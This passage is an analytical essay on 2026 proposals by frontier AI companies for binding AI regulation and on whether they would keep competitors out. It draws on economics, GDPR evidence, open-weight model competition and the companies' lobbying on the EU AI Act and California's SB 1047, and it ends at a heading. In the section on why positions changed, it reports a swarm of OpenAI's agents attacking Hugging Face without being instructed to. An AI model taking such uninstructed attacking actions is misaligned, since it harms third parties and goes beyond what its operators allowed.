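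Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's plan (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would bind developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up could therefore train a very large model and stay exempt until its AI revenue or research spending passed one of those thresholds. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted version would publish a review of it.

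In his June essay, Amodei compared the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's control over aircraft. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wanted an agency with the power to block releases from its first day. The framework is more tentative. Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but left the method to governments and suggested that they could begin with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the danger. Those would include an outside evaluator's finding of serious risk and a failure to complete required reports. Under another option, the agency would have to sue, an approach Amodei was still defending against safety campaigners in December. The framework also asks for regular outside evaluation, but not before every release, so a company could sell a model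 before any outsider had judged it, although an airline could not fly a new aircraft that way.

Neither June plan has a separate rule for open-weight models. Khan pointed out that developers can file the incident reports OpenAI proposes only if they can see how people use their models, so in practice the duty would miss open releases. Anthropic's plan would be awkward for a large open-weight developer in other ways. In extreme cases an agency could order a company to restrict access to a model already in use, which no developer can do once people have downloaded it. Covered developers would also have to protect their model weights against theft, and it is unclear what this would mean for a company that intends to give them away.

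### An industry-funded examiner

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, proposed an American standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the brokerage industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that polices brokers. The AI body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Models below the thresholds, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

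Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That requirement is effectively licensing, and it is a stricter condition on release than the one in Anthropic's framework, although Axios presented Hassabis's plan as the less strict of the two. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger required one.

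The rules could cover open and closed models alike, from any country, and open-source representatives would sit on the board. Hassabis did not explain how the body would keep an open-weight model that failed its tests out of the country when anyone can download a copy. He expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive staff and computing power. The leading companies that helped fund the body would also advise on its first tests, until it could write its own and keep them secret.

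### Proposals to slow down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond testing and argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. It proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals.

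The second essay, on 30 November, turned this into the principles for legislation that Sacks called regulatory capture. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes them at length. Companies would have to repeat their risk assessments each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training, internal use and releases. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, but only if the new model was significantly more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei took the opposite position to OpenAI on state laws. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from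 lawsuits.

Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout. Anthropic had also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which on Lifland's model would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, said in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of the 14 days left him almost speechless.

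Investors did not seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026). One would expect a small unilateral sacrifice from a company that fears the risks but would lose too much by slowing down alone, and equally from one that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

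### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Trigger | Exempt | Who tests | Who can block a release | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's Senate proposal, May 2023 | Capability, or training computation as a substitute | Existing models; small companies | The developer and outsiders | A licensing agency | Exempt at smaller scale |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Potential for severe danger, first judged by computation | Less capable and narrow models | The developer and outside experts | A licensing authority, if governments create one | Perhaps hold back at the frontier until shown to be safe |
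| OpenAI, June 2026 | "Most capable" models, undefined | Models below the undefined line | CAISI; auditors the developer hires | Nobody | No separate rule |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500m revenue or $1bn research spending | Developers below either test | The developer and an outside evaluator | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | No separate rule |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Benchmark scores | All non-frontier models | The standards body, with federal agencies | Nobody at first; later the standards body | Covered if frontier-class |
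| Amodei, November 2026 | New frontier models, including internal use | Companies behind the frontier | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators | The government | Covered if a frontier company makes them |

### Who would feel the rules most

The waiting period and the power to block internal use would hurt the proposer most. A frontier company gains a great deal from using its newest model to help develop the next one, and the company with the best model gains most. But much of the effect depends on what "significantly more capable" means. If a regulator compared each new model with the best existing one, mainly the leader would have to wait, and the others could catch up. If the regulator compared it with the same company's previous model, every company would have to wait, and their ranking would stay roughly the same. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give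 developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests that he had something like the second outcome in mind.

Different ways of slowing down would also affect companies differently. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei preferred to stop models that reach a certain level of capability without a matching improvement in safety. A cap would bind the companies with the most chips, and a regulator could apply it without much judgement. Amodei's rule would favour whichever company could make the best case that its models were safe, and Anthropic has long presented itself as that company. His rule may still be the better one, since a cap would apply regardless of how safe a model is.

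Other provisions would fall on companies trying to catch up. OpenAI promised not to burden start-ups, but Khan called this protection "asserted rather than engineered", because the blueprint does not define its threshold. Start-ups would have to bear the cost of audits and evaluations when they reached the frontier. Under Hassabis's benchmarks, a small company that found a cheap way to build an excellent model would face the full test, though he may not have intended this. Anthropic's plan would exempt the same company because of its small budget.

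One provision in Anthropic's framework would plainly help incumbents. Covered developers would share reports with the government and each other about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model. The safety argument for this is that a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but distillation is also one of the cheapest ways for a trailing company to catch up. OpenAI's blueprint has a comparable provision, which would ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The ban would exclude a rival's model that was never submitted for testing, whether or not it was dangerous.

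All the 2026 plans leave the industry some influence over its examiners. Under OpenAI's plan, large developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Under Anthropic's, they would also engage their own evaluators, although Anthropic recognised that companies might shop for lenient ones and suggested that the government rate evaluators, assign the good ones at random and pay them from a common fund. The body Hassabis proposed would spread the cost across the industry, so no single company could threaten to take its business elsewhere, but it would still depend on the industry for money. Khan wondered why OpenAI wanted private auditors, since there were only about five frontier developers, few enough for the government to examine directly. Khan was more concerned that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of dangerous progress together with the developers, because whoever writes those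 measures largely decides what counts as dangerous.

### Why the positions changed

The companies say they are calling for binding rules again because evidence of danger has grown. This is plausible for Anthropic. In June Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks. In September he cited how quickly AI was helping to build better AI, and an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had not been instructed to attack it. Each request came soon after the events he gave as reasons, and each was stricter than the last. Awkwardly, much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own products, but outsiders could confirm that the Hugging Face attack had happened.

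The evidence explains OpenAI's record much less well. If Altman's position had followed it, he should have wanted licences more in 2025 than in 2023. But the politics in Washington had changed. Senators had asked for ideas on regulation in 2023, and by 2025 they wanted to hear about winning. OpenAI's blueprint later appeared in the same week as a White House executive order on advanced AI. Hassabis had talked to the administration before publishing his plan, and he told Axios that what he was hearing was "very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

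Evidence and politics are hard to separate in 2026 because Mythos changed both. According to Axios, the administration had taken a laissez-faire approach until that scare. Periods when the two conflicted are more informative. In 2025, capabilities were rising but Washington was hostile to regulation. Altman stopped asking for prior approval, while Anthropic kept asking for transparency laws, though by Amodei's own account it tailored its requests to what seemed possible. In the autumn of 2026, while the president was saying that AI needed no regulation, Amodei asked for more than he had in June, including a legal limit on his own company's research. A company that simply followed the political climate would not have asked for that limit, although the climate was not wholly against him, since a White House accord later recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

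OpenAI and Anthropic each made their strictest request while they were ahead, as the moat reading predicts. OpenAI asked for licences six months after launching ChatGPT, when it was the clear leader, and dropped the idea when it had closer competitors. Anthropic asked for a slowdown when, as Karpf observed, it was beating OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public.

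Two cases are not many, though, and fear would produce some of the same pattern, because the leader is also the first to see what the most capable models can do. Hassabis doesn't fit the pattern, since he proposed a compulsory test for release while Anthropic was ahead of Google. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, which doesn't fit either. They may have welcomed the plan because it would slow Anthropic down, but in that case they did not expect it to protect Anthropic's lead.

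## Would such rules keep competitors out?

A rule that burdens a company's competitors usually burdens the company too. The company gains only if the extra profit from weakened rivals exceeds its own cost of complying. Backing a rule to weaken competitors is one form of what economists call "raising rivals' costs," and Salop and Scheffman's 1983 paper of that name shows when the strategy is profitable.

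"Raising Rivals' Costs", a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, compares that strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. That firm loses money first and may never get it back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, because rivals with higher costs produce less and so let it charge more, even if none of them closes. One of the paper's examples is an industry-wide wage agreement, which cost small firms that relied on labour more than large firms that relied on machines. Another is regulation, since a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

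Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), the fringe produces less, and the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. If the rule doesn't change what customers want, the price goes up by this fraction of the fringe's extra cost:

1 ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − m) × S))

Here m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers cut their purchases by D per cent and the fringe expands its output by S per cent. The dominant firm gains if the price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost. If the firm has 60 per cent of the market, S is 2 and D is 1, it can charge about 44 cents more for every dollar that the rule adds to its rivals' costs. If D is 4 because customers have good alternatives outside the industry, it can charge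 only about 17 cents more.

Most of the duties in the AI proposals, such as risk reports and audits, cost about the same however many customers a model has. These are fixed costs, whereas the traditional theory concentrated on variable ones, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. A rival that stays in the market has no reason to charge more for each extra sale because of a fixed cost. Such a cost helps an incumbent mainly when it leads some rivals to leave or never to enter, a possibility that Salop and Scheffman's model also covers. An AI rule's effect on competition therefore depends mainly on which developers it would stop from training a model at all.

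### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a safety law costs every developer the same $10 million per model (the figures are invented). That is 1 per cent of a large company's $1 billion training budget, but 50 per cent of a start-up's $20 million budget. The start-up may well decide to build on someone else's model instead.

Whether the large company gains from this depends on how much of its profit the start-up would have taken. The company ends up $5 million better off if that amount is $15 million, but $6 million worse off if it is only $4 million. A developer with a $20 million budget is rarely much of a threat, so excluding one is unlikely to be worth the money, but deterring twenty might be.

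Now suppose that legislators exempt every developer with a training budget below $100 million.

| Training budget | Cost as a share of budget, no exemption | Cost as a share of budget, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $95 million | about 11% | 0 |
| $200 million | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing and stays in the market. The large company still pays its $10 million, so it loses money by supporting the law unless the law drives out the developer with $200 million, which a 5 per cent cost probably wouldn't do.

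The exemption might, however, lead some developers to keep their budgets just below the threshold. A developer that raises its budget from $95 million to $105 million pays $10 million for the extra training and another $10 million for compliance, so the law doubles the cost of that expansion. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties.

Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and technical staff for a complex certification process, and that start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb", but it gave no figures. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company right at one of the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would spend the equivalent of 2 per cent of its AI revenue ($500 million) or 1 per cent of its research spending ($1 billion). Compliance would have to cost $50 million a year to take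 a tenth of that revenue. Outside reviews and two risk reports a year seem unlikely to cost that much, though an order to delay or withdraw a model easily could.

### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media features. These suppliers handle visitors' personal data, so a website can reduce its legal risk by using fewer of them. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France. On each visit, they recorded which suppliers' servers the site contacted.

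Within a week of the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen from about 14.5 to 12.4. The market also became more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which is close to 0 for an industry of many tiny firms and 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 per cent, and in advertising it rose by 25 per cent. Of the websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9 per cent kept Google. Among suppliers not owned by Google or Facebook, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

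Google still lost customers. The proportion of sites using its visitor-statistics service fell from 78.3 per cent to 72.0 per cent. Google had a larger share of a smaller market, and there were no data on prices, so we can't tell from these figures whether the law made Google richer.

Some economists had expected privacy rules to favour large firms because consumers would more readily let a familiar company use their data. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this. The index rose by 25 points both on sites that used a tool for requesting consent and on sites that did not. Concentration rose because websites chose big suppliers, which they may have thought had better products or were legally safer.

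Most of the effect was gone by the end of the year. Overall concentration was then 0.6 per cent above its starting level, although in advertising it was still 6.3 per cent higher. The later figures are hard to interpret because the law reached so many websites that the researchers had no clean control group, and because the use of suppliers had already been growing by about 6 per cent a year. Regulators fined nobody over these practices until December 2020. The effect may have faded because small suppliers adapted, or because websites noticed that nobody was enforcing the law.

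The comparison supports the critics in one respect. Business customers can favour large suppliers even when no law requires it, which the calculation above leaves out, and an exemption wouldn't necessarily stop them. A bank might insist on a model that an outside evaluator has examined, and an exempt start-up would then have to pay for an examination or lose the bank's business. But under the GDPR, the websites themselves could be fined up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The AI proposals put most duties on the developer, so a customer would have less to fear from choosing a small one.

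### Small start-ups and Amodei's claim

Amodei's August 2026 claim that Anthropic tries to favour smaller competitors holds up fairly well for small start-ups. A start-up below the thresholds in Anthropic's framework would have no compliance costs, while its largest competitors would have some, which is the reverse of using regulation to raise rivals' costs.

His claim that the proposals slow down frontier companies is much weaker for the June framework. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes. A duty to publish reports and admit evaluators would be a very small burden unless it led an agency to block something. The later proposals for a waiting period and a power to stop training would burden the leaders far more.

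"Smaller" is also a relative term. A company with $500 million in revenue is less than a hundredth of Anthropic's size, but it would be at the framework's revenue threshold. Once over it, the company would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on complying with a fixed duty, a share 130 times as large as Anthropic's. That is unlikely to ruin the company, but the law would still put it at a disadvantage against Anthropic, and Amodei's description doesn't fit such a company.

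Falling costs could bring more companies into this position, as Ball warned about compute thresholds. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $40 million today and the price of computation halves every two years. In four years the same run would cost $10 million, and a $10 million compliance bill would equal the full training cost, up from a quarter of it today. Developers who cannot afford such a run today would then be subject to the law, even though their models might be far behind the frontier.

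Whether this happens depends on why training gets cheaper. According to Li (2026), in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train. If developers pay less for each operation, more training runs will cross a compute threshold. But if they need fewer operations, a very capable model can stay below the threshold and won't be covered by the law, though it should be.

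Anthropic's thresholds are less likely than a compute threshold alone to cover small companies as computation gets cheaper, because a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget would remain exempt. But they are more likely to miss an efficient developer of a dangerous model, whose revenue or research spending could be too low to qualify. A legislator who wants to protect small companies has to accept some of this risk. Revising the thresholds regularly would help with both problems, if the agency in charge actually did it.

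### Developers of open-weight models

Exemptions based on size don't help a large developer that publishes its models' weights. If an agency ordered the developer to restrict a model already in use, as Anthropic's framework would allow in extreme cases, the developer could take down only its own copy, not the copies others had downloaded.

A 2026 joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes how people can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. This makes the copies far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. One of the chairmen's examples is the coding platform Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company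 Moonshot AI, and this became known only because an independent developer recognised it. Even users who want to cooperate may need time to replace a model. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

A general duty of recall would therefore be worse for an open-weight developer than any compliance cost. The developer couldn't comply however much it spent, so its only safe course would be not to publish the weights. This is the strongest part of the case that LeCun and Ng have made since 2023, and it applies to rich and poor companies alike.

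The same fact is also the safety argument for treating open-weight models differently, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one. The chairmen wrote that an American frontier developer had tested the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu and reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer put this ability at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen added that anyone could strip out the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computation. The comparison with Mythos comes from one of Zhipu's competitors, so it deserves some caution. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, also identified the model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks.

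A law could address this danger without making open release impossible. It could require a test before publication, while the developer still controls the weights, and afterwards require only what the developer can do, such as warning users and ending its own distribution. Some developers would have to keep their models private, but only those whose models were dangerous. Amodei has said he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their particular risks. That statement is consistent with a test before publication but not with a recall duty that has no exception for published weights.

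### How much competition open-weight models provide

By late 2026 many people used open-weight models as substitutes for frontier companies' closed models, so restricting them could benefit those companies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

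The gap has been short for some time and shows no clear trend. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka compares only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

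The models are also cheap. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much for the model as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on a widely used index (58 against 55). Kimi K3.1 Pro was no cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, however. In August, Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was cutting the prices of two models by 80 and 20 per cent and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise. Chinese competition is a likely cause, although the cost of running models was falling anyway.

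Estimates of how many customers the closed companies have lost depend on the measure. Liu cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, showing that eight of the ten models that processed the most text were Chinese. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty task categories. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that they were still far from the norm in large businesses, where several executives were only experimenting. Spending understates their use, however. Airbnb runs adapted versions of a Chinese model on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and told the House committees that it has never paid the model's developer.

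Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, suggests a way to reconcile these figures. Once an open model can do a task, the price of that task collapses, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A frontier company can therefore earn a lot from the newest tasks while losing most of the older ones to open models. It would gain much more from removing open-weight models than from removing a few start-ups with $20 million each.

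Removing open-weight competitors would be harder, because the strongest ones come from China. An American law that bound only American developers would raise costs for Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon but not for Moonshot. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the Chinese models would be an alternative outside the regulated industry, so D would be high and the American companies could pass on little of their extra cost. Sacks warns that regulation would both protect Anthropic from competitors and give China an advantage. Both could happen if the law hurt American start-ups and open-weight developers while Chinese ones escaped it, but Anthropic would still face its closest open-weight competitors.

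The law would keep competitors out only if it also stopped American customers from using models that hadn't passed the American process. OpenAI's blueprint would do this for federal agencies. The House chairmen want to go further in one respect. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). American frontier companies would benefit, and the committees had consulted frontier developers during the inquiry. But the chairmen also recommend an American initiative to build open-weight models, which would give the same companies a new competitor.

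### Well-funded followers

A company that spends billions on AI but trails the leaders can afford audits as easily as they can. Rules that slow its efforts to catch up are a bigger threat to it, and restrictions on distillation are the clearest example. The House chairmen concluded that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that major developers used fraudulent accounts to extract them. If that is right, effective action against distillation would set followers back far more than a reporting duty would. It would also protect the leaders from something they can reasonably regard as theft, so their support for it is weak evidence that they are attempting regulatory capture.

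Salop and Scheffman describe another way the leaders could gain at the followers' expense. If barriers already protect an industry from new firms and its customers have few alternatives, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase the industry's profits, because prices may rise more than average costs do. Exempting small start-ups wouldn't rule this out, since they couldn't replace a frontier model. Followers could, especially if they were free to keep developing models while the leaders paused. Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the 64 days between the releases of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and the closed model it matched, so a few consecutive pauses that bound only the leaders might let a follower catch up.

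## What did the companies do when binding laws were on the table?

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states adopted binding rules for the most capable models, and California's governor vetoed a stricter set. The companies had to respond to specific clauses, often in letters that are now public, while their answers might still change the law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In 2022 legislators were debating whether general-purpose models, which customers can put to almost any use, should count as high-risk too. That September OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

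In the white paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The draft law exempted a provider that told customers not to use its model for high-risk purposes, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think someone might misuse it. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

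OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text for a human's, preferring to rely on labelling rules. It wanted to update models for safety reasons without a new official assessment each time, as long as it reversed any update that proved harmful. Perrigo adds that the company sought exceptions in employment and education, for example for a model that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check.

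The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included much of what OpenAI had asked for. It did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, it left out the amendment about human-sounding text, and it gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. An analyst at the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on providers of general-purpose models, so it's hard to say how much of the result was due to OpenAI.

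Perrigo contrasted these requests with Altman's public calls for regulation in 2023. But the white paper predates Altman's Senate testimony by about eight months, and OpenAI said EU policymakers had asked for the paper. Altman's statements in May 2023 are better evidence of inconsistency. That month he asked the Senate for licensing, but also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

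OpenAI argued against a high-risk label on every general-purpose model, although a company seeking protection from competitors might have welcomed the label because it would have been expensive for small developers. But the exemption OpenAI proposed would have suited its own business, since OpenAI could watch for misuse and open-weight developers usually cannot.

The Act eventually covered OpenAI's models despite the lobbying. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's sudden popularity surprised EU legislators. The final law of 2024 has separate duties for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

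In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic and smaller European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and Google signed but warned about the Act's unintended consequences. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

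Signing the code is weak evidence that a company wants regulation. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the code gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. Meta's refusal is more informative, because Meta gave up that simpler route to register an objection.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was a much harder test. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, and versions of them that someone had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The version that reached the governor would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage), and be able to switch off the models they directly controlled. The state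 attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Because of the words "directly controlled", an open-weight developer would not have had to recall copies that other people had downloaded. But the duty of care remained, and it was hard to predict how a court would apply it to a model whose safeguards someone else had removed. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software and models, told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to avoid harming the open-source community.

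The large companies were less conciliatory. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a mandate to meet standards that did not exist yet, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Local News Matters quoted Google's warning that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders, who feared that vague wording could "kill California tech". Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun campaigned against the bill, and Ng told Fortune (2024) that SB 1047 was not among the sensible proposals for AI regulation.

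Fortune also reported opponents' claim that the bill could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies, but most of those companies were trying to defeat it. The main exception was xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was then well behind the leaders, so it had no lead for the bill to protect.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better able to manage, and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. It suggested that states work on subjects such as biased hiring, deepfakes and data centres.

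Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since OpenAI did object to giving the attorney general and a new state board responsibility for catastrophic risks. But it suggested no changes to the duties in the bill, and its argument would apply to any state law on catastrophic risk, however well drafted.

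Altman had asked for a federal licensing agency fifteen months earlier, and someone who wants that can oppose a state law without being inconsistent. But OpenAI did not mention licences in its letter. The federal bills it said it supported would have given the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened access to AI research resources and paid for training and education. None of them would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), former employees complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it when it was proposed.

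### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature a "support if amended" letter on 23 July. It would not support the bill as written, but promised to if legislators made all the changes it listed.

Anthropic's most important proposed change concerned when the state could act. Under the original bill, California could sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would help define what was adequate. Anthropic wanted each company to write and publish its own safety plan, whose contents the state would not prescribe. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement a plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help determine whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that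 AI safety was too young a field for officials to know which precautions worked.

Anthropic also made about a dozen smaller requests. Many would have eased duties that fell only on developers of models costing over $100 million. For example, it wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and narrower protection for whistleblowers. It also asked legislators to delete a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it considered unrelated to safety. That rule might have helped small customers get the same terms as large ones.

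Two other requests would have reduced the bill's reach. Anthropic wanted a company that adapted someone else's model to be exempt from the bill's duties unless it spent at least $10 million or 10 per cent of the original cost, whichever was greater. It also wanted a state agency to be able to raise the threshold for covered models over time. A company that hoped to use the bill against smaller rivals would have had no reason to ask for either change.

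Legislators made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. According to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), the amended bill gave the state less power over AI companies, and Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". On the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division but kept the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also addressed OpenAI's main argument, saying federal rules might be best in theory but Congress would probably not act in time.

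While the outcome was still undecided, Anthropic gave lukewarm support to a strict bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic wanted weak rules in 2024, but only moderate evidence, because Anthropic had first helped remove the provisions it disliked most. It also told Newsom that the remaining burden was feasible for companies like itself, since it already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required.

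Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. His stated reason for rejecting the bill was thus the threshold that protected small developers. A law that also covered smaller models would have been much more useful to a company trying to keep out competitors.

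### Disclosure laws in California and New York

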